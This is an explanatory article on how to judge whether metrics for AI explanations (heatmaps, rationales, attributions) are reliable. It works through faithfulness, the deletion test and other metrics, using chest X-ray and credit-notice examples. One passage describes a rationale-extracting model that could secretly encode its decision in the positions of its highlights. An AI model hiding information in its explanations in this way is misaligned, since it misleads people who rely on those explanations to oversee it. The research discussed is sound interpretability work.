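# How to tell whether a metric for AI explanations is reliable enough to judge AI systems by

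## What it means to judge a system through its explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. An explanation method takes a model, and usually an input, and returns an account of what the model did. The account may be a heatmap over an image, a ranking of the columns in a loan application or a paragraph of reasoning. People use these accounts to judge systems whose inner workings they cannot follow. Since an account can be wrong, researchers have also proposed explanation metrics, which score the quality of an explanation or the method behind it. These metrics often give conflicting results, so anyone who wants to rely on one has to evaluate the metric as well, which researchers call meta-evaluation.

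### From model to judgement

Suppose an auditor has to decide whether a hospital may use a classifier to check chest X-rays for pneumonia. She wants to know whether its output depends on the lungs or on something unrelated to disease, such as a tag that shows which hospital took the X-ray. She runs an explanation method on an X-ray classified as positive, and the resulting heatmap is brightest over the left lung. The method scores high on a published metric, and she approves the classifier.

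Her worry about the tag has a real precedent. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained classifiers on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and random guessing gives 0.5. The classifier trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

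The team then trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient, visible in the corner of the image. Because these heatmaps come from the hospital-identifying network, they show that the cue was available but not whether the pneumonia classifier used it. Another experiment makes it likely that the classifier used hospital cues to some extent. When pneumonia rates were equal at the two training hospitals, the AUC was almost the same inside those hospitals (0.739) and outside them (0.732). When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 inside and fell to 0.641 outside.

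An auditor who judges a system through its explanations relies on four stages, each of which feeds the next: the model, the explanation, the metric and the auditor's verdict. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) describes the first three and how uncertainty at each stage passes on to the next. An error at any of these stages can end up in the verdict.

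An error can start with the model. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that the quality of a heatmap depends on the classifier as well as on the explanation method, and that a random classifier gives random heatmaps. If a classifier has learned little about images from a particular hospital's scanner, the heatmap may be close to noise even though the method works well elsewhere.

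A wrong judgment can start with a misleading explanation. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) warn in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that a heatmap may overlap with a lesion because of image structure or preprocessing, without showing the evidence the model used. The auditor's map could likewise cover the lung while the score depended on the token.

The metric can then miss the mistake or introduce another. Hedström and colleagues scored three explanation methods for a digit classifier with different metrics that were all supposed to measure the same quality. One method, which uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, came first or last depending on the metric. An auditor who had looked up only one of those metrics would not have known that another reversed the order.

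The last step can fail even when the earlier ones hold. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions and found that about 36 of them were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Because traces of the hospital are spread so widely, a bright area over the lung, even an accurate one, does not prove that the classifier responds to disease there.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this last step directly in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using two classifiers, three sites in the United States and Vietnam, and 303,768 decisions per classifier. Their heatmaps changed when they scrambled the classifiers' weights, so the maps did depend on what the classifiers had learned. But on a set of findings that radiologists had also located, the peak of the map fell inside the reference outline at most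 57.5% of the time, against 88.8% for the radiologists. The team also measured how much each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector that already used the classifier's confidence raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011. The measure captured whether a map was anatomically plausible, not whether it was faithful to the model, so the result counts only against the inference that a map in the right place means a correct decision, which is similar to the inference the auditor made.

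A user's confidence in a classifier doesn't show whether its explanations are good. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) distinguishes trust from appropriate trust, which is a user's ability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones and act accordingly. A clear heatmap may increase trust without improving that ability. The paper reviewed fifteen surveys and found no threshold, for any criterion, above which an explanation counts as good enough.

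### Faithfulness and plausibility

The auditor's heatmap is an attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. The features here are pixels, but in other systems they are words or table columns. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation is unfaithful, she may rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

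Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. It differs from faithfulness, and an explanation can have either property without the other. A heatmap that marks the metal token looks absurd to a radiologist, but it is faithful if the classifier really depends on the token. Samek and colleagues make the same point with a handwritten 3. A map that covers the whole digit looks sensible, but those pixels alone do not distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. Part of the evidence for a 3 is the empty space on its left, where the other digits have a stroke.

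Experiments show that looking at heatmaps reveals little about how faithful they are to the model. Poolpol and colleagues studied breast scans, and every class-specific method they tested highlighted the lesion in their malignant example. They then removed patches of the scans in order of claimed importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where a lower figure suggests a more faithful map. Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, scored 0.336, and its close variant HiResCAM scored 0.417, while removing patches in random order gave 0.512. A third method tied with Grad-CAM at 0.336, although its maps for healthy tissue looked noticeably different. The classifier was right on only 57% of test cases, which limits how far these rankings carry over to stronger models. The main point still holds, because faithfulness depends on how well a map reflects the model's behavior,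 whether or not the model is accurate.

### Validity, reliability and the missing right answer

The auditor needs a metric that is both valid and reliable, as those terms are used in psychological testing. A valid metric measures what it is meant to measure. A reliable metric gives consistent results under conditions that should not change them. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), who brought these ideas to heatmap metrics in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, state that a metric must be reliable to be valid but can be reliable without being valid.

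A side check used by Samek and colleagues shows how a reliable measure can still be invalid for a particular purpose. They saved heatmaps as image files and compared the file sizes, reasoning that a tidy map compresses better than a noisy one. File size is about as reliable as a measure can be, because a given file has the same size every time it is checked. It is a reasonable measure of tidiness, but it would be an invalid measure of faithfulness because a neat blob over the wrong part of the image also compresses well.

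To establish validity directly, a researcher would compare the metric's scores with the correct explanations. Radiologists can label each X-ray to check the classifier's predictions, but nobody can label what the network used to make them. A radiologist can outline the disease, but the network may not have based its prediction on that area. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had 6,963,081 parameters, and networks of this kind combine features in non-linear ways, which makes it hard to separate one pixel's effect from that of its neighbours. Tomsett and colleagues tried to get around the problem with images generated by fixed rules, but they could get correct maps only from very simple models, and the findings did not match what they saw with more complex models and data.

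Hedström and colleagues use the term "Challenge of Unverifiability" for the problem that explanations and metric scores, unlike inputs and models, have no labels to check them against. A metric scores an explanation that nobody can verify, so nobody can verify the score either. Researchers can still test whether a metric is reliable without knowing the correct explanation. They keep the explanation method and the metric fixed, alter the image or the model's weights so slightly that the prediction stays the same, and see whether the metric's score holds steady. Hedström and colleagues' MetaQuantus framework runs tests of this sort on metrics.

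The argument rules out checking validity directly on an ordinary network, but some indirect evidence is still available. Because a valid metric must be reliable, a metric that fails a fair test of reliability is also invalid, and showing this requires no ground truth. An auditor learns much less from a pass. Shanklin and colleagues add that even when a metric measures something reliably, it remains an open question whether that was the right thing to measure.

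### Six families of metric

Metrics for explanations measure different properties, and only some measure how faithful an explanation is to the model. Hedström and colleagues sort the metrics into six families, a grouping that comes from Quantus, an earlier software toolkit by Hedström and others. A later review, *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), applies the same six families to models that combine text, images and other data, and Seth and Sankarapu (2025) use them in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, which calls for standard metrics.

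Faithfulness metrics estimate how closely an explanation follows the model's behaviour, often by changing features and measuring the effect on the output. Robustness metrics measure how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Localisation metrics check whether the highlighted area falls inside a region people have marked as relevant, such as a radiologist's outline. Complexity metrics give higher scores to simpler explanations, which pick out fewer features. Randomisation metrics measure how much the explanation changes when the model's weights or training labels are scrambled. Axiomatic metrics test whether a method obeys a formal rule, such as the rule that attributions must add up to the model's output.

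These differences matter a lot to the auditor. If the classifier depends on the metal token, a heatmap that correctly marks the token would score poorly on localisation, because the token lies outside the lungs. Formal rules cannot replace a test of faithfulness either. Tomsett and colleagues observe that a method that gives every pixel the same importance satisfies several of the proposed axioms but is useless as an explanation.

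### The deletion test

One of the first metrics for faithfulness was the deletion test. Sebastian Bach and others outlined it in 2015 for black-and-white images, and Samek and colleagues, Bach among them, extended it to colour. The reasoning is that if an attribution has found the regions on which the model depends, removing those regions should make the model's score fall quickly. The procedure runs as follows:

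1. Rank the regions of the image by their attribution, from most to least important.
2. Record the model's score for the class that it predicted on the intact image.
3. Remove the first region in the ranking by overwriting its pixels, and record the new score.
4. Remove the next region as well, leaving the earlier ones overwritten, and continue for L steps.
5. Average the drops in score over the steps, and then over all the images.

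The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum, for k = 0 to L, of [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], averaged over all images

Here x₀ is the intact image, xₖ is the image after k removals, and f is the model's score. The divisor is L + 1 because the sum includes the k = 0 term, which is always zero. When the most relevant regions are removed first, a larger AOPC suggests a more faithful attribution. The test can also remove the least relevant regions first, in which case the score should fall more slowly, so a smaller AOPC is better.

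Suppose a model's score is 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1c, where a, b and c are its three features. All three equal 1, so the score starts at 1.0. Removing a feature sets it to 0.

| Order of removal | Drop after 1 step | Drop after 2 steps | Drop after 3 steps | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | (0 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9)/4 = 0.55 |
| c, b, a | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | (0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9)/4 = 0.35 |

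An attribution that correctly ranks a above b above c scores 0.55 with the most relevant first and 0.35 with the least relevant first, a gap of 0.20 in the right direction. An attribution that reverses the ranking scores 0.35 and 0.55 instead.

An AOPC means little without the score of a random ordering for comparison. On this model, the best ranking scores 0.55, and the average over all six possible orders is 0.45. If the three weights were equal, at 0.3 each, every order would score 0.45, and the test could not be used to distinguish good attributions from bad ones. The test also uses only the order of the features. Attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 match the model's weights exactly, but attributions of 0.9, 0.02 and 0.01 would earn the same AOPC.

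The example is easy because each feature adds its own fixed amount to the score. If the formula were 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.4bc, removing b, c, or both would lower the score by the same 0.4. There is no single correct way to divide that 0.4 between b and c, which is a small example of why ground truth for explanations is difficult to establish.

Samek and colleagues ran the test on real images by overwriting 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels in each image, or 15.7% of its area, with random values. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance, and used 5,040 images from each of three collections. Other replacement values were possible, and Poolpol and colleagues found that a different choice can change which method ranks first. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, had the highest AOPC on all three collections.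 Bach had also helped devise that method, though the team argued that the test did not favour it.

The gradient-based heatmaps beat a random ordering, at least over the first removals, on images from the collection that had supplied the classifier's training data. With the same classifier, they did worse than random on a second collection. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the second collection's images, which lay outside what the classifier had learned. A low AOPC can therefore come from the pairing of model and data as well as from a poor explanation method, and an auditor cannot tell which from the score alone.

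## Choosing what the metric should measure

Researchers cannot tell from the definition of faithfulness which experiment to run. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) surveyed research on language models and found no consistent formal definition of it. Researchers had each written tests for the properties they thought a good explanation should have, and the tests were often inconsistent with one another.

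When the auditor with the chest X-rays looks for a metric, she could take the bright area over the left lung to mean that the classifier's score would fall if the lung were removed from the image, that the lung alone would produce the same score, or that each region's brightness shows how much it adds to the score. Some of these claims can be true of a classifier while others are false, and different metrics test different claims.

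### Four metrics and the claims they test

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric called infidelity, which treats attributions as predictions. If a feature changes by some amount, its attribution multiplied by that amount should match the change in the model's score. The metric alters the input in many ways and averages the squared error:

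infidelity = average over changes I of [φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here x is the input, f is the model's score, φ is the list of attributions, and I is the list of amounts subtracted from the features. φ · I is the sum of each attribution times the amount subtracted from its feature. Lower is better, and zero means every prediction was exact.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, set a looser standard. When several features go, the fall in the score should be proportional to the sum of their attributions. Their metric, faithfulness correlation, uses sets S that all contain the same number of features:

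faithfulness correlation = correlation, over sets S, between the sum of φᵢ for i in S and f(x) − f(x with S replaced)

The best possible value is 1. Bhatt and colleagues used a random sample of the sets and warned that the estimate could be inaccurate. Even an image divided into only 49 regions has about 8.2 billion possible sets of ten regions.

The three-feature model from the deletion test shows how these metrics differ. Its score is 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1c, and the table shows the effect of removing one feature at a time by setting it to 0.

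| Attributions for a, b, c | AOPC (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.55 | 9.45 | 1.00 |

All three attributions tie on AOPC, which ignores amounts. The attributions in the last row are ten times too large. They score very badly on infidelity, but their correlation is still perfect because correlation ignores scale. This error in scale matters only if someone will read the numbers as amounts.

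The other two metrics are for explanations that contain no amounts at all. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. A passage or set of words offered as the reason for an output is called a rationale. For a rationale R, they defined:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

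Comprehensiveness tests whether the model's output depends on the rationale, so a large drop is good. Sufficiency tests whether the rationale is enough to produce the output, so a small drop is good, although readers might expect from the name that a higher number is better. DeYoung and colleagues score an attribution by turning it into a rationale made up of the top k words, where k is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. They also offer versions that average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

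A researcher who uses infidelity must also choose how to change the input. Yeh and colleagues proved that this choice determines which explanation method does best. With tiny changes to single features, the best explanation approaches the gradient. If the metric sets one feature at a time to zero, occlusion does best, because it records the effect of removing each feature. If the metric moves the whole input to a reference point in one step, any method whose attributions add up to the total change in the model's score is optimal.

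For example, in the model 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.4bc, occlusion gives a, b and c attributions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, because removing either b or c lowers the score by the full 0.4. Splitting the joint effect of b and c equally gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. If the metric removes one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the equal split has 0.027. If it removes all three together, the score falls by 0.9. The equal split's attributions add up to 0.9, so its infidelity is 0, while occlusion's add up to 1.3, so its infidelity is 0.16. The infidelity values are correct in both cases, even though they rank the two methods in opposite orders.

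The replacement value also has a significant effect on faithfulness metrics of this kind, according to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022). Bhatt and colleagues left it open, mentioning the mean of the training data as one option. Two papers can also use the same name for different measurements. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) keeps the names sufficiency and comprehensiveness but counts how often the predicted class changes instead of measuring the drop in probability.

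### How two metrics reverse a ranking

Suppose a classifier scores how likely a film review is to be negative, and the review contains the words "dull" (A), "slow" (B) and "painfully" (C). The score is 0.9 if C appears with at least one of A and B, 0.6 if at least one of A and B appears without C, and 0.1 if neither A nor B appears.

| Rationale | Score with the rationale alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
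|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {C} | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {A, B} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| {A, C} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

{A} is the better one-word rationale by sufficiency, but {C} is better by comprehensiveness. The word "dull" produces most of the negative score on its own, but removing it changes nothing because "slow" keeps the score the same. Removing "painfully" lowers the score, although the word has little effect by itself. The two-word rationales reverse in the same way, with {A, C} better by sufficiency and {A, B} by comprehensiveness. The example gives every score exactly, so there is no measurement error. If the classifier calls a review negative above 0.5 and the metrics count only changes of class, {A} and {C} tie on comprehensiveness and {A} is still better by sufficiency, so the conflict between them disappears.

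The results of DeYoung and colleagues, who used language models of the late 2010s, show similar conflicts. They compared gradients with attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a network's internal summary of the text. On five of the seven datasets, gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. The sufficiency gaps on those five were small, between 0.009 and 0.015. On each dataset, one method scored best on both metrics. On six of the seven, that method was LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text.

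The choice matters more when the question is whether gradients are better than chance. Gradients beat a random ordering of the words on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but did worse than random on sufficiency in three, one of them by only 0.002.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different attribution first. They built a model with four features and compared three attributions for the same output. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the disagreement does not require strange behaviour from the model.

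### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

To find out where metrics part ways, Shanklin and colleagues break each one into three choices, which together form its specification. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the metric sets against the original. The assessment is the rule for grading the explanation on each comparison. The aggregation combines the grades into one score. They rebuilt eight metrics in this form:

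| Metric | Comparisons | What earns a good grade | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs altered by a chosen kind of change | Predicted change close to the actual change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Sets of equal size replaced | Drops that rise and fall with the summed attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Large drop | Mean (one comparison) |
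| AOPC | Growing sets of top-ranked regions removed | Large drop | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | Top-ranked features altered | Large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale removed | Small drop | Mean (one comparison) |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | High score | Mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | All other features altered | Small change in either direction | Mean |

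Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same assessment and differ only in their comparisons. The prediction gap on important features differs from both in how it treats a highlighted word whose removal raises the model's score. It counts the rise in the explanation's favour, whereas comprehensiveness counts it against the explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why metrics might disagree: researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, share one idea but fill in its details differently, or try to measure exactly the same quantity and make different errors. They argue that the second reason best explains the differences among these eight metrics. Every rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original metric does, so the differences in the table are between the quantities being measured, and better computation would not remove them.

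The framework used by Shanklin and colleagues includes only metrics that judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. This makes part of their argument weaker than it looks, because they cite that shared method as the reason the eight metrics have a common standard of accuracy. The framework excludes tests that retrain the model, for example, and anyone who thinks faithfulness concerns a network's internal computation would object to the selection.

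Their other argument, which does not depend on the selection, is that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim. A heatmap or a set of words does not make one on its own. The same rationale can mean "the output depends on these words" or "these words are enough". Someone has to choose a reading before the explanation can be tested, and the film review shows that this choice can change the result.

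Sufficiency and comprehensiveness answer different questions, so an auditor who averages them when they conflict would mix the two answers. Averaging them or seeing whether they converge would make sense if they were noisy measurements of one quantity. Measurement error is a separate problem, because small samples and the unnatural inputs created by removing parts of the input can distort even a well-chosen metric.

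### The case of credit-denial notices

In the United States, a lender that denies credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". Shanklin and colleagues read this as a legal requirement for faithfulness and used it to test whether the setting in which an explanation is used can determine the choice of metric.

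The law does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, or to use any particular method for choosing the reasons they give. The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. One picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or just above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said that the duty to give reasons applied in full to lenders using complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the legal requirement still stands.

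Vijayan Nair and other researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed a procedure for writing these notices in 2022, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. It works as follows:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Calculate the difference between the applicant and the reference in the log-odds of default, a score that rises with the predicted risk.
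4. Divide this difference among the factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Each factor's share is its average effect over every order in which the factors could switch from the reference values to the applicant's.
5. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation. So the bank's procedure contains a faithfulness metric, although nobody presented it as one, and the choices behind it need the same justification as those behind any other metric.

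A notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, so the reference profile should reflect the standard for approval, as it does in the first official example. The law is also meant to help applicants see where they fell short, which favours a reference close to the passing score over one far above it. Nair's team allowed for such a reference, but their illustration used a favourable profile set at the 75th percentile of each input.

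How to treat factors that act together remains an open question. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

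Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would not always solve the problem. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so both would get zero. The same happens with "dull" and "slow" in the film review. The law does not specify which treatment is right, and Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule. They argue from the law's wording and purposes, and did not test how applicants use the notices.

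### Is faithfulness one thing?

A rival view is that faithfulness already has one correct meaning, which is that the explanation correctly identifies what caused the output. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses this definition to evaluate language models that explain their own answers. It estimates how strongly each concept in a question affects the answer and how often the model's explanations cite that concept as a cause, then correlates the two. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a causal explanation as a set of claims about what would happen if someone altered the thing explained. A proper check must therefore be able to prove the explanation wrong.

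The causal view gives good grounds for rejecting some metrics, such as those that only compare a heatmap with a radiologist's outline. But it does not settle whether to measure sufficiency or comprehensiveness, because every number in the film-review table is the effect of an intervention on the text. Removing "dull" has no effect, while adding it to an empty review raises the score from 0.1 to 0.6, so someone still has to decide which interventions count.

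A correct causal account can also mislead people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) studied systems in which one component highlights part of a text and a second predicts from that part alone. Researchers usually accept such highlights as faithful because the second component saw nothing else. But the first component could make the decision itself and signal it through its choice of highlights, for example by highlighting the start of the text for one class and the end for another.

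To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess the system's decision from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On news articles from four topics, the network was right 35% to 42% of the time for three such systems, against 25% by chance. The positions therefore carried enough information for a code, though this does not prove that the systems used one. Jacovi and Goldberg keep the causal definition but add that the causal account must match what people take the explanation to mean. They thereby bring the reader's interpretation back into the definition, much as Shanklin and colleagues do.

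In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading faithfulness instead of treating it as a matter of yes or no. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and critics can always find a counterexample. It would be more useful to know whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. The auditor, for example, only needs a method that works on chest X-rays. But a grade requires a scale, and the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scales rank {A} and {C} in opposite orders.

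*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The test compares the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. This differs from measuring how well people perform a task with explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg reject as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to spot the errors, although the highlights would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Predicting the model's own behaviour is a more relevant test, but the ranking could again change depending on which related inputs are chosen.

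The most sceptical view is that current faithfulness metrics are unfit for use. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested metrics on decision trees, whose correct explanations can be worked out, in two experiments with datasets of 52,000 images. Even the best metric differed by 30% from the value a perfect explanation should receive, and the study concluded that none was reliable enough for real applications. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a proposal for healthcare, excludes such metrics until they are validated.

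A metric can deviate by 30% because it estimates its quantity badly or because it measures something other than what the tree's explanation states. Choosing a better specification fixes only the second problem, so the sceptics are right that even a well-justified metric needs testing before anyone relies on it. Their results do not show that faithfulness is impossible to measure, and the healthcare framework allows for metrics that pass validation later.

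### Questions to answer before picking a metric

An auditor can narrow the choice of metric by answering the following questions, preferably before she sees any scores. The four-feature example shows that a developer who chooses after seeing the scores may be able to find a metric that favours almost any explanation.

1. **What decision depends on the explanation, and what must be true for it to be sound?** The auditor wants to approve the classifier because the heatmap is bright over the lung and dark over the hospital's metal token. She needs to know that the dark regions do not matter. Altering those regions and checking that the score stays the same tests this directly. Comprehensiveness does not, because removing the lung could lower the score even if the classifier also used the token.
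2. **Will people read the explanation as amounts, as a ranking or as a set?** AOPC cannot show whether amounts are right, and infidelity may penalise an attribution for errors of scale that nobody will notice.
3. **What should the comparison be with?** A credit notice needs a reference near the passing score. For an X-ray, the auditor must decide what a missing region should look like. The explanation method may have its own reference point, which is one of five choices that Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, ask researchers to report. If the method measures importance relative to a black image and the metric fills regions with the average colour, a poor score may only reflect the mismatch.
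4. **Should features change one at a time or together?** Single changes miss features that can stand in for each other, like "dull" and "slow". With joint changes, someone has to decide how to share the effect.
5. **Which response counts in the explanation's favour?** The options include a fall in the score, a change in either direction, a steady score and a change of class.
6. **How should the results be combined?** A mean over thousands of X-rays can look good while the explanations fail for one hospital. If the auditor's decision covers every hospital, she needs the results for each one separately.

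## Removing features without distorting the score

Most faithfulness metrics require the auditor to remove parts of an X-ray, but an image classifier needs a number at every pixel, so she has to overwrite each part with something like black, grey or noise. The classifier then responds to the new content as well as to the loss of the old.

### Why a falling score can mislead

A model's behaviour is predictable only on inputs that resemble its training data. Inputs that differ from that data, such as an X-ray covered in grey squares, are called out-of-distribution. If the pneumonia score falls after the auditor greys out the left lung, the cause may be the missing lung or the unfamiliar look of the image.

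Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of intact test photographs from the ImageNet dataset. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information a network needs, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images. In a deletion test, the whole fall in accuracy would have counted as evidence that the missing pixels mattered.

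Tabular data has the same problem. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, turned each categorical feature into a set of yes-or-no columns, one per category, and used a metric that replaces features one by one. If the replacement value is zero, overwriting the set's only "yes" leaves a record that belongs to none of those categories.

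Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the metric misleads people even though it correctly records the change in the model's score, because readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, and a metric "removes" a word by replacing it with a special mask token. The metric then compares the model's output for each word with its output for that token, which never appeared in this training. The model's output for the token depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights, so the same explanation could get different scores on two copies of the model that treat real words identically.

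### How the hole can reveal the class

A blank region can still carry information because its outline is visible. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the left for one class and on the right for the other. A network trained on the altered images can infer the class from the hole's position.

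Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal about an image's class by training a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

They express the problem in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the altered image:

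I(x′; C) = I(x′; C given M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C given x′)

The left side is the class information in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is the information that comes from the remaining pixels. The second term is the class information in the mask. The third term would offset the second, but a solid fill colour makes the mask easy to recover from the image, so the third term falls to zero and the mask's contribution stays in the result.

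### How the replacement value changes the ranking

The value used to replace a removed feature can reverse a ranking even when no input is out-of-distribution. Suppose a model's score is 0.6a + 0.4b, both features average 0.5 across the dataset, and one input has a = 0.5 and b = 0.7.

| Replacement value | Drop when a is replaced | Drop when b is replaced | More important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
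| 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 | a |
| 0.5 (the mean) | 0 | 0.08 | b |

When the deletion test replaces features with zeros, an attribution that ranks feature *a* first scores better than one with the opposite order (AOPC 0.293 against 0.287). When the test uses the mean instead, that attribution scores worse (0.027 against 0.053). Replacing features with zero measures what each one adds compared with nothing, while using the mean measures how this input differs from a typical one. Feature *a* already equals its mean, so replacing it changes nothing, even though the model gives it the larger weight. Similarly, if the auditor fills regions with average grey, any part of the X-ray that is already average grey will seem unimportant.

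In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found such reversals on real networks. They used over 2,000 ImageNet photographs to run the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet50, a standard image network of the mid-2010s. They tried eleven replacements, including black, noise, average colours, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The methods' ranking changed greatly from one replacement to another. It was just as unstable on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches.

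They also analysed a linear model, where each feature has a fixed weight. If the deletion test replaces features with zero, the best order for removing them depends on each feature's weight multiplied by its value. Occlusion produces that order, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. If the test adds random noise to a feature instead, the best order depends on the weights alone. So the choice of replacement favours one group of methods over another, even in a linear model.

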